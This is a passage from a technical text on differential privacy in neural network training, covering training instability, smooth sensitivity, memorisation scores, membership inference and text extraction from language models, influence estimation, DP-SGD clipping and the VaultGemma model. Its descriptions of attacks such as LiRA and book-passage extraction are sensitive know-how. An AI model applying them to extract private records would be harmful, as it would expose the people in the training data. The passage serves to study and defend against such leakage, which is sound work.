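Jordan repeated the test with a different network, also on CIFAR-10, multiplying one randomly chosen weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks trained with different random seeds. After short training runs, the figures were 7.0–7.5% for the altered network and about 8.5% for different seeds. Well-trained networks hardly differ in accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would not notice these disagreements. After 64 epochs, the estimated accuracy on new images of the same kind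 had a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points between runs.

To find out when training is most sensitive to small changes, Kwok and colleagues trained a network for a while, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and continued training both on the same data in the same order. They then measured the barrier between the two networks, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line from one final set of weights to the other. A high barrier means the networks ended in separate valleys of the loss. Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to produce a high barrier, but the same changes had much less effect after just 0.5% of the training time. Reordering the neurons to match the two networks as closely as possible didn't lower the barriers, which suggests the networks had learned different functions, though a better matching method might have found more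 agreement.

Networks already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable. This matters for privacy because developers often take a model trained on public text and fine-tune it, or train it further, on private records. But more pre-training didn't always help. When Kwok and colleagues tested versions of the language model BERT, the version with the most pre-training was the least stable on two of the language tasks. They saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned a larger model, OLMo, on mathematics problems.

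### What instability implies about privacy

All three experiments changed weights, while sensitivity concerns changing a record. But a different record soon leads to different weights. When the training program first reads it, the program computes a different gradient, and the two runs' weights then usually differ by far more than the last digit of one number. From then on, the two runs are like a network and its altered copy. Jordan reports that varying only the first batch of data has an effect similar to altering a weight. Kwok and colleagues also produced barriers with alterations that imitated one extra training step on a batch, even when the alterations were only 0.01% of the size of the starting weights.

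However, the effect of changing a record may depend on when it is used in training. In Summers and Dinneen's 500-epoch runs, every image is used within the first 0.2% of training, when a network is probably most sensitive. A large language model may be trained on a document only once or twice, perhaps late in training, when a small change has less effect. The worst case still includes a record that is used early.

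Sensitivity is the greatest distance between weights over all neighbouring datasets, and none of these experiments measures it. They compare a small sample of runs, mostly by their predictions. Typical distances may be far below any worst-case bound. Kwok and colleagues found, for example, that the distance between runs did not grow exponentially during training, as it would if it were repeatedly stretched by a fixed percentage. But the experiments do undermine the argument that one record out of millions must have a negligible effect on the weights because it contributes so little to each step.

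A developer could try to estimate the sensitivity by retraining with many different records swapped in. *Pain-Free Random Differential Privacy with Sensitivity Sampling* (2017) develops this idea for functions that are hard to analyse. The resulting guarantee, random differential privacy, is weaker than ordinary differential privacy because it covers typical data drawn from some population and may fail on the rest. The highly unusual records that most need protection are also the most likely to be missing from the sample.

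One record may also move the weights a long way without revealing anything to an attacker, if the change looks no different from the effect of a new random seed. Ordinary training already produces widely varying weights because its starting weights and data order are random, and this randomness may well hide many records in practice.

Random seeds scatter the weights, but that doesn't prove a bound. A network could memorise an unusual phone number under every seed, and an attacker could extract it from any of the models. To establish an ε, the developer would have to compare the probabilities of every possible set of weights under every pair of neighbouring datasets, and nobody has a formula for these probabilities. If the developer publishes the seed so that others can reproduce the run, there may be almost no randomness left to hide anything.

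For convex models, where the mathematics is tractable, the randomness of training can contribute to the privacy guarantee. Chen, Lee and Kifer, in *Rényi Differentially Private ERM for Smooth Objectives*, use the randomness inside gradient descent to justify adding less noise to the final weights.

### Fitting the noise to the actual data

Statisticians faced high sensitivity before neural networks made it a pressing problem. The median age, for example, has a sensitivity of 100 years. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011) defines the local sensitivity of a function f at a dataset D as the most that f can change when one record of D changes.

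Scaling the noise to the local sensitivity is not safe. In a dataset of 101 patients, with 52 aged 0 and 49 aged 100, the median age is 0 and no single change can move it. The local sensitivity is therefore zero, and the mechanism would publish exactly 0 with no noise. If one of the younger patients were 100 instead, the median would still be 0, but one further change could raise it to 100. The local sensitivity would be 100, and the mechanism would add a lot of noise. Anyone who sees an answer of exactly 0 can rule out the second dataset, so the amount of noise reveals one patient's age.

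Smooth sensitivity avoids this by changing gradually from one dataset to the next. Let A_k(D) be the largest local sensitivity of any dataset that differs from D in at most k records. The smooth sensitivity is

S*(D) = max over k = 0, 1, …, n of e^(−βk) · A_k(D)

The smooth sensitivity, S*, gives dangerous datasets less weight the further they are from the actual one, at a rate set by β (beta). S* is never below the local sensitivity, and changing one record changes S* by a factor of at most e^β, so the scale of the noise reveals little about that record. If 90 of the patients are aged 0 and 11 are aged 100, it takes 39 changes to reach a dataset where one more change could move the median from 0 to 100. With β = 0.1, the smooth sensitivity is 100 · e^(−3.9), or about 2, instead of 100.

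Propose-test-release, which Dwork and Lei introduced in 2009, tests how far the data is from the nearest dangerous dataset. The analyst first proposes a limit b on the local sensitivity, without looking at the data. A program counts how many records would have to change before the local sensitivity exceeded b. One record can change this count by at most 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1/ε is enough to protect the count. If the noisy count is above a threshold of about ln(1/δ)/ε, the program publishes the answer with noise scaled to b. Otherwise it refuses to answer. The δ allows for the small chance that the noise lets a dangerous dataset pass.

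With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 28 records. For the 90 younger and 11 older patients, the analyst could even propose b = 0. The count would then be 39, so the test would nearly always pass and the program would publish the exact median.

Both methods depend on knowing how f behaves on datasets other than the actual one. For a neural network, computing even the local sensitivity would require retraining with every possible replacement for every record, and both methods would require the same for datasets that differ from the actual one in more records. Steinke and Steinke conclude that smooth sensitivity and propose-test-release are practical only in special cases where someone can work out the relevant quantities analytically. Even for much simpler functions, such as finding the centres of clusters in data, Nissim and colleagues knew no efficient way to compute or approximate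 the smooth sensitivity.

More computing power might not help, because these methods reduce the noise only if the function is stable around the actual data. The instability experiments suggest that the weights of a network trained from scratch are not stable around ordinary datasets either. If so, the local sensitivity would be large, and the smooth sensitivity would be at least as large. Propose-test-release would return no answer unless the analyst proposed a very large b.

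Smooth sensitivity also works poorly for long vectors. In the formula in the survey *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning* (2014), β shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the vector's length. For a billion weights at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, β is about four in a million, up to a constant factor. A dataset that differs in 100,000 records would still count at about two thirds of full weight, so the smooth sensitivity would be little better than the worst case.

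### Splitting the data

Nissim and colleagues proposed another method, sample-and-aggregate, that requires no knowledge of the function. In its simplest form, the analyst splits the records into separate groups, runs the function on each group, and combines the results with a differentially private procedure, such as a noisy median. Since each record is in only one group, it can affect only one result, however unstable the function is. The privacy proof concerns only the combining step.

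The method uses data inefficiently. For a single number at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the analysis by Steinke and Steinke requires about 29 groups, a figure that omits a factor that grows extremely slowly with the number of possible answers. With 100,000 records, each group has about 3,400, and the final answer is about as accurate as an ordinary estimate from that many records.

Steinke and Steinke reduce this loss by letting the groups overlap. In one version, the analyst makes 30 groups and runs the function on every pair, so each run uses twice as much data but there are 435 runs. They also prove that any method that treats the function as a black box needs either a lot of data or a lot of runs. *Privately Estimating Monotone Statistics in Polynomial Time* (2026) presents a faster method, but only for monotone statistics, such as counts, which never fall when someone adds a record. The method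 doesn't cover a network's weights, because adding a record can raise or lower them.

To release a neural network this way, a developer would have to combine many separately trained sets of weights into one. Averaging them usually gives a poor model, because the networks tend to lie in different low-loss regions with higher loss between them. The average would also need too much noise. Suppose the developer trains 1,000 networks and limits each weight vector to length R. One record can still move the average by up to 2R/1,000. With a billion weights and the same ε and δ, the noise vector would be about 670 times as long as R.

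Developers who use sample-and-aggregate with neural networks keep the weights hidden and publish the result of a noisy vote among the models. To publish the weights, they have to limit each record's influence during training by clipping its gradient at every step.

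## How much does one record change an ordinary model's answers?

Two networks can have very different weights and still give the same answers. Most people see only a model's answers, so unstable weights might be harmless if no answer depended much on a single record. Researchers have tested this for models trained without differential privacy by training many of them with and without particular records and comparing their answers.

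One record hardly affects average accuracy. If adding an image to the training data corrects one answer on a test set of 10,000 images, accuracy rises by 0.01 percentage points, which is less than the usual difference between two training runs on the same data. But the record may determine the answer to a question about its own contents. If Anna Berg's phone number appears in just one document, a model trained without that document can produce the number only by chance.

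### Leave-one-out memorisation

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much image classifiers depend on single training images. Let record i be an image xᵢ with the label yᵢ. Its leave-one-out memorisation is

mem(i) = Pr[model trained on D labels xᵢ as yᵢ] − Pr[model trained on D without record i labels xᵢ as yᵢ]

The probabilities come from the randomness of training. A score near 1 means the model labels the image correctly only if it trained on that image. A score near 0 usually means the model can learn enough from other images to label this one correctly.

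Measuring the scores directly would require retraining many times without each image, which would take millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the images. They could then reuse the same models for every image, comparing those trained with it to those trained without it. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. By their error formula, the typical error in a score is at most about 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.035 for CIFAR-100.

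About 32% of the ImageNet images scored at least 0.3. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. Images that scored near 1 were mostly atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, while those near 0 looked like ordinary members of their class.

These scores imply a minimum ε for ordinary training. Let p be the probability of the right label with the record and q the probability without it, so the score m is p − q. With a negligible δ, differential privacy requires p ≤ e^ε · q and, for the opposite event, 1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p). Adding the two inequalities gives 1 + m ≤ e^ε · (1 − m), or

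ε ≥ ln( (1 + m) / (1 − m) )

A score of 0.3 therefore rules out any ε below about 0.6, and a score of 0.95 rules out any ε below about 3.7. Feldman and Zhang's scores are averages over random subsets of the data, but these limits still hold because at least one subset must have a score at or above the average. They are only lower limits on ε, because another record might have a larger effect.

Some training images also strongly affected the model's answers on test images. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the probability of the right answer on a similar test image by at least 0.15. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these depended this strongly on only one training image. When they removed all the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of that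 loss came from the 888 affected images, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. These figures don't measure the effect of any one record, because many were removed together. Feldman's explanation is that a classifier has to memorise rare cases to get similar ones right.

They also tried a method that took less compute, which kept the lower layers of one trained network fixed and retrained only the last layer on each subset. Only 38 images then scored above 0.25, instead of 18,099. The last layer is a linear classifier, which is stable, but the result doesn't show that the whole network was stable, because the lower layers had already trained on every image and most of the memorisation had taken place there.

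### Single documents in language models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues applied the same method to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They scored a model by how often it correctly predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) in a document. They trained 400 models for each of three text collections. Each model had about 112 million weights and was trained on a random quarter of roughly two million documents.

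In the news collection, 85% of documents never scored above 0.2. An old American Jewish Congress announcement, written entirely in capital letters, had one of the highest scores, 0.65. Tables and texts in several languages also tended to score high. Stock-market posts written from a template scored below 0.04, because a model trained without one of them could still learn the same wording from the others.

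The average score is roughly the gap between a model's accuracy on its training documents and its accuracy on new ones. For the news collection, accuracy was 47.6% on training documents and 31.1% on new ones, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 epochs, or passes through the data, whereas developers of large models often use only one. A typical document might therefore score lower in a large training run, although larger models also have more capacity to memorise.

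For most new documents, no single training document changed the model's accuracy much. The exceptions were mainly near-copies of a training document. Training on a news story about a book by Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on an almost identical story from another website by 12 percentage points. Training on a report of a turkey recall raised accuracy on a differently worded report of the same recall by less than four points. In these models, a document mostly affected predictions of its own wording. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models would also show strong effects between documents that share facts but not phrases.

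### Membership inference

A slightly lower loss on a record may be enough to suggest to an attacker that it was in the training data, even if the model's answer doesn't change from wrong to right. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of this on language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to one billion weights, on up to 50 million web texts each.

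The attack, called LiRA (short for likelihood ratio attack), tests whether a record was in a target model's training data. The attacker trains 128 reference models, about half of them on data that includes the record, and measures each model's loss on the record. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on the record and another to the losses of those that didn't. If the target model's loss is more probable under the first curve than under the second, the attacker guesses that the target trained on the record.

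Hayes and colleagues measured the attack's success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5. After one pass through the training data, with the usual ratio of data to weights, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The largest model reached only 0.553, but AUC did not fall steadily with model size. The attack worked better when models trained on the same data more than once. For one small model, AUC was 0.620 after one pass through its dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. For another, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

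For many individual records, the attack's probability of identifying a true member was often near 0.5, or chance. It also varied widely between runs, so a new random seed could reverse the guess. Longer texts and texts that came later in training were easier to detect.

The attack was more accurate on the records it scored as most likely to be members. Of the top 1,000, 713 were members, compared with half of all candidates. Yet Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract the text of any of those 713 with a meaningful probability. Even for the easiest one, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens.

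Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, offer an explanation for why the average record is hard to detect. They trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store at most about 3.6 bits per weight. If this also holds for large models, one with eight billion weights can store about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token if spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens of training text.

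Morris and colleagues also derived a formula for how well an attacker can identify training records by checking whether a model's loss on a record is below a cutoff. They tested it on models with about 125 million and 1.5 billion weights. On the larger model, the attack's success score (0.5 is guessing) was 0.96 with 19 million training sequences and 0.55 with 171 million. The formula predicts that the attack fails on the average record once a model has trained on at least 100 tokens per weight, as today's models generally have. The prediction applies to a simpler attack than LiRA, which compares the model's loss on a record with the losses of reference models.

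A limit on total storage restricts the average amount stored per record, but some records can take up much more than the average. A random ten-digit phone number needs about 33 bits, so 29 billion bits could hold more than 800 million such numbers. The capacity estimate therefore doesn't rule out that the model has stored Anna Berg's number.

### Extracting text

To measure extraction, researchers usually give a model the start of a training text and calculate the probability that it produces the rest. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did this for 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, about ten characters at a time, using the first 50 tokens as the prompt and the last 50 as the target. They counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of producing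 the exact target was at least 0.1%.

Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta released in 2024, passed this test for about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books in its training data. The rate varied widely between books. With the threshold raised to 1%, the extracted passages covered 90.89% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but only 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. Cooper and colleagues could reproduce nearly all of the *Harry Potter* book starting from its first few words.

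In a test of the method on books published after the model's training, no passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion, except for copyright notices and popular quotations. The extracted passages were therefore almost certainly memorised.

The *Harry Potter* result doesn't measure the effect of a single record, however. Copies of famous books and quotations from them appear across the web, so a model trained without the Books3 copy might reproduce much of the text anyway. Another model in the study, Phi 4, had not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet it could complete passages from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama that one of the test books quoted. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues had already found that extraction increases with the number of copies in the training data, as well as with model size and prompt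 length. Leave-one-out memorisation decreases as the number of copies grows, because the other copies make up for the missing one.

Extraction tests can also miss passages that a model reproduces with small changes, which can still reveal private details such as someone's medical history. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues added up the probabilities of many continuations that differ from the original by a few tokens. For OLMo 2 32B, this raised the share of Wikipedia passages counted as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages that the models never reproduced exactly had a probability of more than 85% of appearing in slightly altered form.

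Even a very low extraction probability can imply a large ε. A random guess at Anna Berg's ten-digit number has a one in ten billion chance of being right. Suppose a model trained on her record produced the number once in a thousand answers, and a model trained without the record did no better than chance. The difference in probability would be only 0.001, which looks negligible as a memorisation score. But the record would have made the answer ten million times more likely, so ε would have to be at least 16.

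### Influence and the random seed

Training thousands of models is too expensive for most developers, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a record's influence from one or a few runs. Randomness in training makes this difficult. Zhang and colleagues note that a model trained with a document and one trained without it differ for so many other reasons that comparing them gives only weak evidence of the document's effect.

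In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images of the digit 1. Standard methods gave one of the two a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. A developer who deleted the records scored as most influential would have deleted different ones after each run.

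One solution is to hold the randomness in training fixed. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) kept the starting parameters and the order of the data the same, then calculated how a small change in each record's weight would affect the final model. They used this to predict the loss on test items after removing a random 1% of the training data. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a language model with two billion parameters. Earlier methods reached 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than guessing for the language model.

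The method requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and Ilyas and Engstrom point out that many standard procedures don't. The method also describes the effect of removing a record under one random seed, whereas differential privacy concerns how removing it changes the whole distribution of models.

Removing one record can change how much a model's predictions vary between training runs, which an average over many seeds doesn't show. In a small regression experiment, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) found a record whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. An attacker could use that difference in spread as evidence of whether the record was in the training data.

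Panda and colleagues therefore measure influence with a tool from differential privacy, the trade-off curve. Suppose someone trains a model with or without a certain record and reports one measurement, such as the model's loss on a test question. An observer who knows how this measurement varies in each case tries to work out whether the record was present. For each false-alarm rate α, the trade-off curve gives the lowest miss rate β that any test can achieve. If the record has no effect on the measurement, the observer can only guess, and β is 1 − α. The further the curve lies below that line, the greater the record's influence. Panda and colleagues call this measure f-influence, after the function f that describes the curve.

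A curve can show differences between records that have the same average effect. Suppose removing one record always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the rest. Both effects average 0.1 points, but the curves differ and may cross, so neither record is more influential in every respect.

Training consists of many small, similar steps. Panda and colleagues adapt a result from differential privacy which shows that, when many such steps combine, the curve approaches the one for telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ. A single number then describes the record's influence:

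μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the normal probability function used earlier for Gaussian noise. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the record about 26% of the time if μ is 1 and about 91% of the time if μ is 3.

Their algorithm estimates μ in a single training run by comparing the gradients of training records with the gradient of a test question at many points during the run. They tested it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on instructions, some of which had subtly biased answers about Joe Biden. One biased answer got a μ of 2.64, while an older method based on average similarity gave it a score of 0.04 and did not rank it among the most influential records. Across three runs, the new scores also varied 64% less than the older method's. They are still estimates, because measurements from successive points in one run are not independent and the algorithm reports the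 largest μ it finds over many thresholds.

Even an exact μ would not guarantee privacy. Panda and colleagues explain that f-influence describes records in one given dataset, whereas differential privacy covers the worst case over all neighbouring datasets. An f-influence value also covers only one chosen measurement. Someone with the weights can make any other measurement, and a record with no detectable effect on one answer may have a large effect on another.

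### The records with large effects

The probability that a model labels a particular image correctly is a function of the training data, so it has a sensitivity. For Feldman and Zhang's highest-scoring images, removing one record lowered this probability from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the sensitivity is close to 1, the maximum for a probability. Most records had a much smaller effect, but sensitivity is the largest change that one record can cause, so ordinary training is not a low-sensitivity function.

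Few developers of large models could afford to find the records with large effects and delete them before training the final model. Zhang and colleagues needed 400 models to score the documents in each collection. The scores also depend on the rest of the data. If two documents contain Anna Berg's phone number, each may score low because the model can learn the number from the other. If a developer deleted one as a precaution, the other would be the only source of the number, and its score could rise sharply.

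Unusual formatting, rare words and late appearance in training all make a large effect more likely, but a record without these features is not necessarily safe. Deleting records according to their scores can also reveal information, because whether one person's record stays in can depend on the contents of another person's record. The amount of noise revealed information in the same way when it was fitted to the local sensitivity of a median.

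## How does clipping impose a bound on each training step?

In each training step, clipping shortens any record's gradient that is longer than a fixed number C, so no record can contribute more than C to the update. Private training limits each update because nobody can calculate how far one record can move a neural network's weights over a whole training run. Without clipping, a gradient can be arbitrarily long, and *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (Lee and Kifer, 2020) points out that enough noise to hide any possible record would make the result useless. Clipping also doesn't require knowing the maximum slope of the loss, which theorists often assume is known. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) objects that for deep networks this maximum is usually unknown and may be impossible to compute,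 because it covers every possible record and every possible setting of the weights.

Clipping is the central step of differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ponomareva and colleagues trace the method to 2013 work by Song and colleagues on linear classifiers, whose gradients have a known bound and so don't need clipping. Abadi and colleagues adapted DP-SGD to deep networks in 2016.

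### One step of DP-SGD

Before training, the developer fixes C, the expected batch size B, the learning rate η (eta) and the noise multiplier σ, which is the standard deviation of the noise in units of C. The program then repeats these operations at every step:

1. Sample a batch by including each of the n records independently with probability B/n.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss for each record in the batch separately.
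3. Clip each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by B, multiply by η, and subtract the result from the weights.

In a model with two weights, a batch of three records might have gradients (3, 4), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −2), with lengths 5, 1 and 2. With C = 1, clipping divides the first by 5, leaves the second unchanged and halves the third, which gives (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1). Their sum is (1.2, 0.6). If the random noise is (0.5, −0.3), the noisy sum is (1.7, 0.3). With B = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, the two weights fall by about 0.057 and 0.01.

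Removing the first record changes the sum before noise from (1.2, 0.6) to (0.6, −0.2), a distance of 1. Adding a record with the gradient (−3000, 4000) to the original batch changes the sum to (0.6, 1.4), also a distance of 1. Without clipping, that record would have moved the sum by 5,000. The L2 sensitivity of the sum is therefore C, whatever the network or the data. If neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record, the sensitivity is 2C, because the new gradient can point the opposite way from the old one.

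Developers also use clipping in ordinary training to stop an occasional huge gradient from disrupting a run, but they usually clip the average gradient of the whole batch. This does little to limit one record's influence, because a record with an enormous gradient could reverse the average's direction, changing the clipped average by up to twice the clipping threshold C, however large the batch is. When the program instead clips each record's gradient before averaging over a batch of size B, one record can move the average by at most C/B.

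The calculation also assumes that a record affects only its own gradient. Batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers, breaks this assumption by rescaling each record's internal values according to the other records in the batch. One record can then alter all the gradients in the batch, so clipping each gradient separately no longer limits that record's total effect to C. Ponomareva and colleagues list batch normalisation among the components that developers have to adjust.

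### Why unstable training no longer matters

Each noisy sum is an application of the Gaussian mechanism, with sensitivity C and noise of standard deviation σC. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) explains that updating the weights with this sum is post-processing. The same is true if the developer feeds the noisy gradient into a more elaborate update rule, such as the Adam optimiser.

Clipping bounds each step even when training is unstable, because the bound applies to runs that have produced the same noisy sums so far. Without that condition, a record that changed the weights at step 1 could change every other record's gradient at step 2, and the two sums could differ by far more than C. Suppose runs on D and D′ have produced the same noisy sums. Both started from the same weights and updated them using only those sums, so their weights are still the same. Every record the datasets share therefore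 has the same gradient in both runs. For any given selection of the shared records, the next sums, before noise is added, can differ only by the clipped gradient of the extra record, so they are at most C apart.

If the two runs have different weights, their noisy sums must have differed at an earlier step, and the privacy loss counted for that step already covers what an observer could learn from the difference. The composition rule holds however strongly each step depends on the results of earlier ones, just as it does when an analyst chooses each database query based on previous answers. Ponomareva and colleagues note that the mechanism's output is technically the whole sequence of noisy gradients, so the guarantee also covers every intermediate version of the model. The developer must keep the noise secret, however, because anyone who could subtract it would recover the exact sums.

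DP-SGD thus limits how much statistical evidence the weights give about whether a record was in the training data, but it does not usefully limit the distance between two trained models. Suppose the developer trains on D and D′ with the same starting weights, batches and noise. After the first update that includes the extra record, the two sets of weights are at most ηC/B apart. After that, the other records' gradients may differ too, and the runs may end as far apart as those in the instability experiments. But the noise makes many final models possible, with nearly the same probabilities under both datasets, so someone who sees one model cannot reliably tell which dataset produced it.

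### VaultGemma

Google released the one billion weights of its language model VaultGemma in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the company's announcement, described it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google trained it on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models, about 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. One record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

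In the model's technical report, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe training for 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. These settings guarantee an ε of 2 for the whole run. They define neighbouring datasets by blanking out one sequence, which removes its gradient from the sum, so the sensitivity is C.

A noise multiplier of 0.614 gives little protection on its own. An attacker might know every other gradient in a batch, and also know that a sequence would be in that batch if it was in the data at all. The gradient sums with and without the sequence could then be C apart, with noise that has a standard deviation of only 0.614C along the line between them. In that case, the trade-off curve has μ = 1/0.614, or about 1.63, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the sequence about 49% of the time. Most of VaultGemma's protection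 comes from random sampling, because any one sequence enters only a tiny fraction of the batches and the attacker doesn't know which.

The noise is small in any one direction, but it affects all billion weights, so the whole noise vector has a length of about 0.614C times the square root of a billion, or 19,400C. Dividing by the batch size of 517,989 reduces this to about 0.04C, while the average clipped gradient can be at most about C long. With a batch of 1,000 sequences and the same noise multiplier, the noise would be about 19C long, far longer than the gradient.

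Private training uses very large batches because they reduce the noise in the average of the clipped gradients. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, multiplying the batch size by some factor divides this noise by nearly the same factor, at the same ε and number of steps. The noise multiplier has to rise slightly because each record is sampled more often, and beyond a certain batch size the benefit fades. To find good settings for language models, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained models with 4 million to 778 million weights. They varied the ratio of the noise multiplier to the batch size from 1/64 down to about 1/8,000,000; VaultGemma's is about 1/840,000. Sinha and McKenna conclude that a developer should train a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than would be best without privacy.

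### Choosing C

The choice of C doesn't affect ε, because doubling C doubles both a record's largest contribution and the noise that hides it. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues do not report VaultGemma's C, but readers can check the privacy calculation without it.

C affects how well the model learns. If C is much larger than the length of a typical gradient, clipping changes almost nothing, but the program adds enough noise to hide gradients far longer than those that occur. If C is small, the updates shrink, though the developer can compensate with a higher learning rate. When every gradient is longer than C, halving C and doubling the learning rate produces the same update, including its noise. Ponomareva and colleagues describe an image-classification experiment in which accuracy stayed the same over a wide range of settings as long as the product of C and the learning rate was constant.

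Developers therefore tend to choose a clipping bound C small enough to shorten most gradients. McKenna and colleagues used C = 1 in all their experiments and checked that it shortened most gradients. Records then contribute vectors of nearly equal length, so a record on which the model does very badly can hardly affect the step more than one on which it does moderately badly.

To choose C, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest training without noise at several values of C, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and taking the smallest at which the model is only slightly worse than an unclipped one. If the developer runs these trials on the private records, the chosen C can reveal something about them, much as the hospital's cap would if it were set at the largest bill. The developer can instead estimate C privately during training, but this is more complicated, and a carefully tuned fixed C usually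 works just as well.

### The bias that clipping introduces

Clipping can change the direction of an update as well as its size. In the example with three records, the original gradients add up to (3.6, 2.8) and the clipped ones to (1.2, 0.6), which points about 11 degrees away. The noise is zero on average, so its effects partly cancel over many steps, whereas clipping may shift the update in the same direction every time.

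Chen and colleagues give an example with a single weight x, where the loss on each record is half the squared distance between x and the record's value. The three values are −3, −3 and 9, so the best x is their average, 1. There the gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which cancel. Clipping with C = 1 changes them to 1, 1 and −1, and their average of 1/3 pushes x downwards. x keeps falling until it reaches −2.5, where the clipped gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which cancel. Clipping has moved the answer most of the way from the average to the median, −3, because the record at 9 can no longer outweigh the other two.

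In the second example, the values are −3 and 3 and the best x is 0. For any x between −2 and 2, the clipped gradients are 1 and −1. They cancel, so training without noise stops at any x in that range.

Smaller steps don't remove the bias. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, show that clipping the gradient of the whole dataset only slows training down, since it leaves the direction unchanged. When the program clips gradients from single records or random batches, training may never reach a point where the true gradient is zero. Write s for the typical distance between one of these gradients and the true gradient. Koloskova and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, training can bring the length of the true gradient down to

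min( s, s²/C )

and that no better general guarantee is possible. A C well above s makes the remaining gradient small, but it also means more noise. If C is below s, as it probably is when clipping shortens most gradients near the end of training, the limit is s itself. In the example with −3, −3 and 9, s is about 5.7, and the true gradient at the final point has length 3.5.

Exact convergence is possible under stronger assumptions. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) proves it for training with clipping and noise if the distance between the sampled gradients and the true gradient never exceeds a fixed limit. Koloskova and colleagues had already criticized this assumption because a single outlier in the data can make the limit very large.

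Clipped training nevertheless works much better in practice than these worst cases suggest. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the errors from clipping largely cancel if the records' gradients lie symmetrically around the true gradient, so the average clipped gradient still points broadly the right way. Some of the gradients must also lie close to the true one. None do in the symmetric example with −3 and 3, so training gets stuck there. When they trained image classifiers on two standard datasets, the gradients were lopsided at the start but soon became nearly symmetric. They judged this from two-dimensional projections of the gradients of small networks, so the evidence for large language models is indirect.

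To reduce the bias that clipping introduces, Chen and colleagues add extra noise to each gradient before clipping, which makes the distribution more symmetric but the updates more erratic. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the program measures a gradient's length. Directions in which gradients are usually large count for less, so clipping removes less of the useful signal, and those directions get more of the noise. The program identifies these directions from earlier noisy gradients, so this does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Accuracy rose from 60.9% to 62.2% on ImageNette, a small set of photographs, at ε = 8, and by half a point on one language task. On the other seven tasks the gain was less than 0.3 points, so either this method removes only a little of the bias or the bias was not the main problem there.

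### The cost of separate gradients

Ordinary training processes a batch of records together and computes only their total gradient, not a separate gradient for each record. DP-SGD requires the length of each record's gradient. For a model with a billion weights, one gradient takes about 4 gigabytes at the usual 32 bits per number, so storing half a million at once would take about two million gigabytes.

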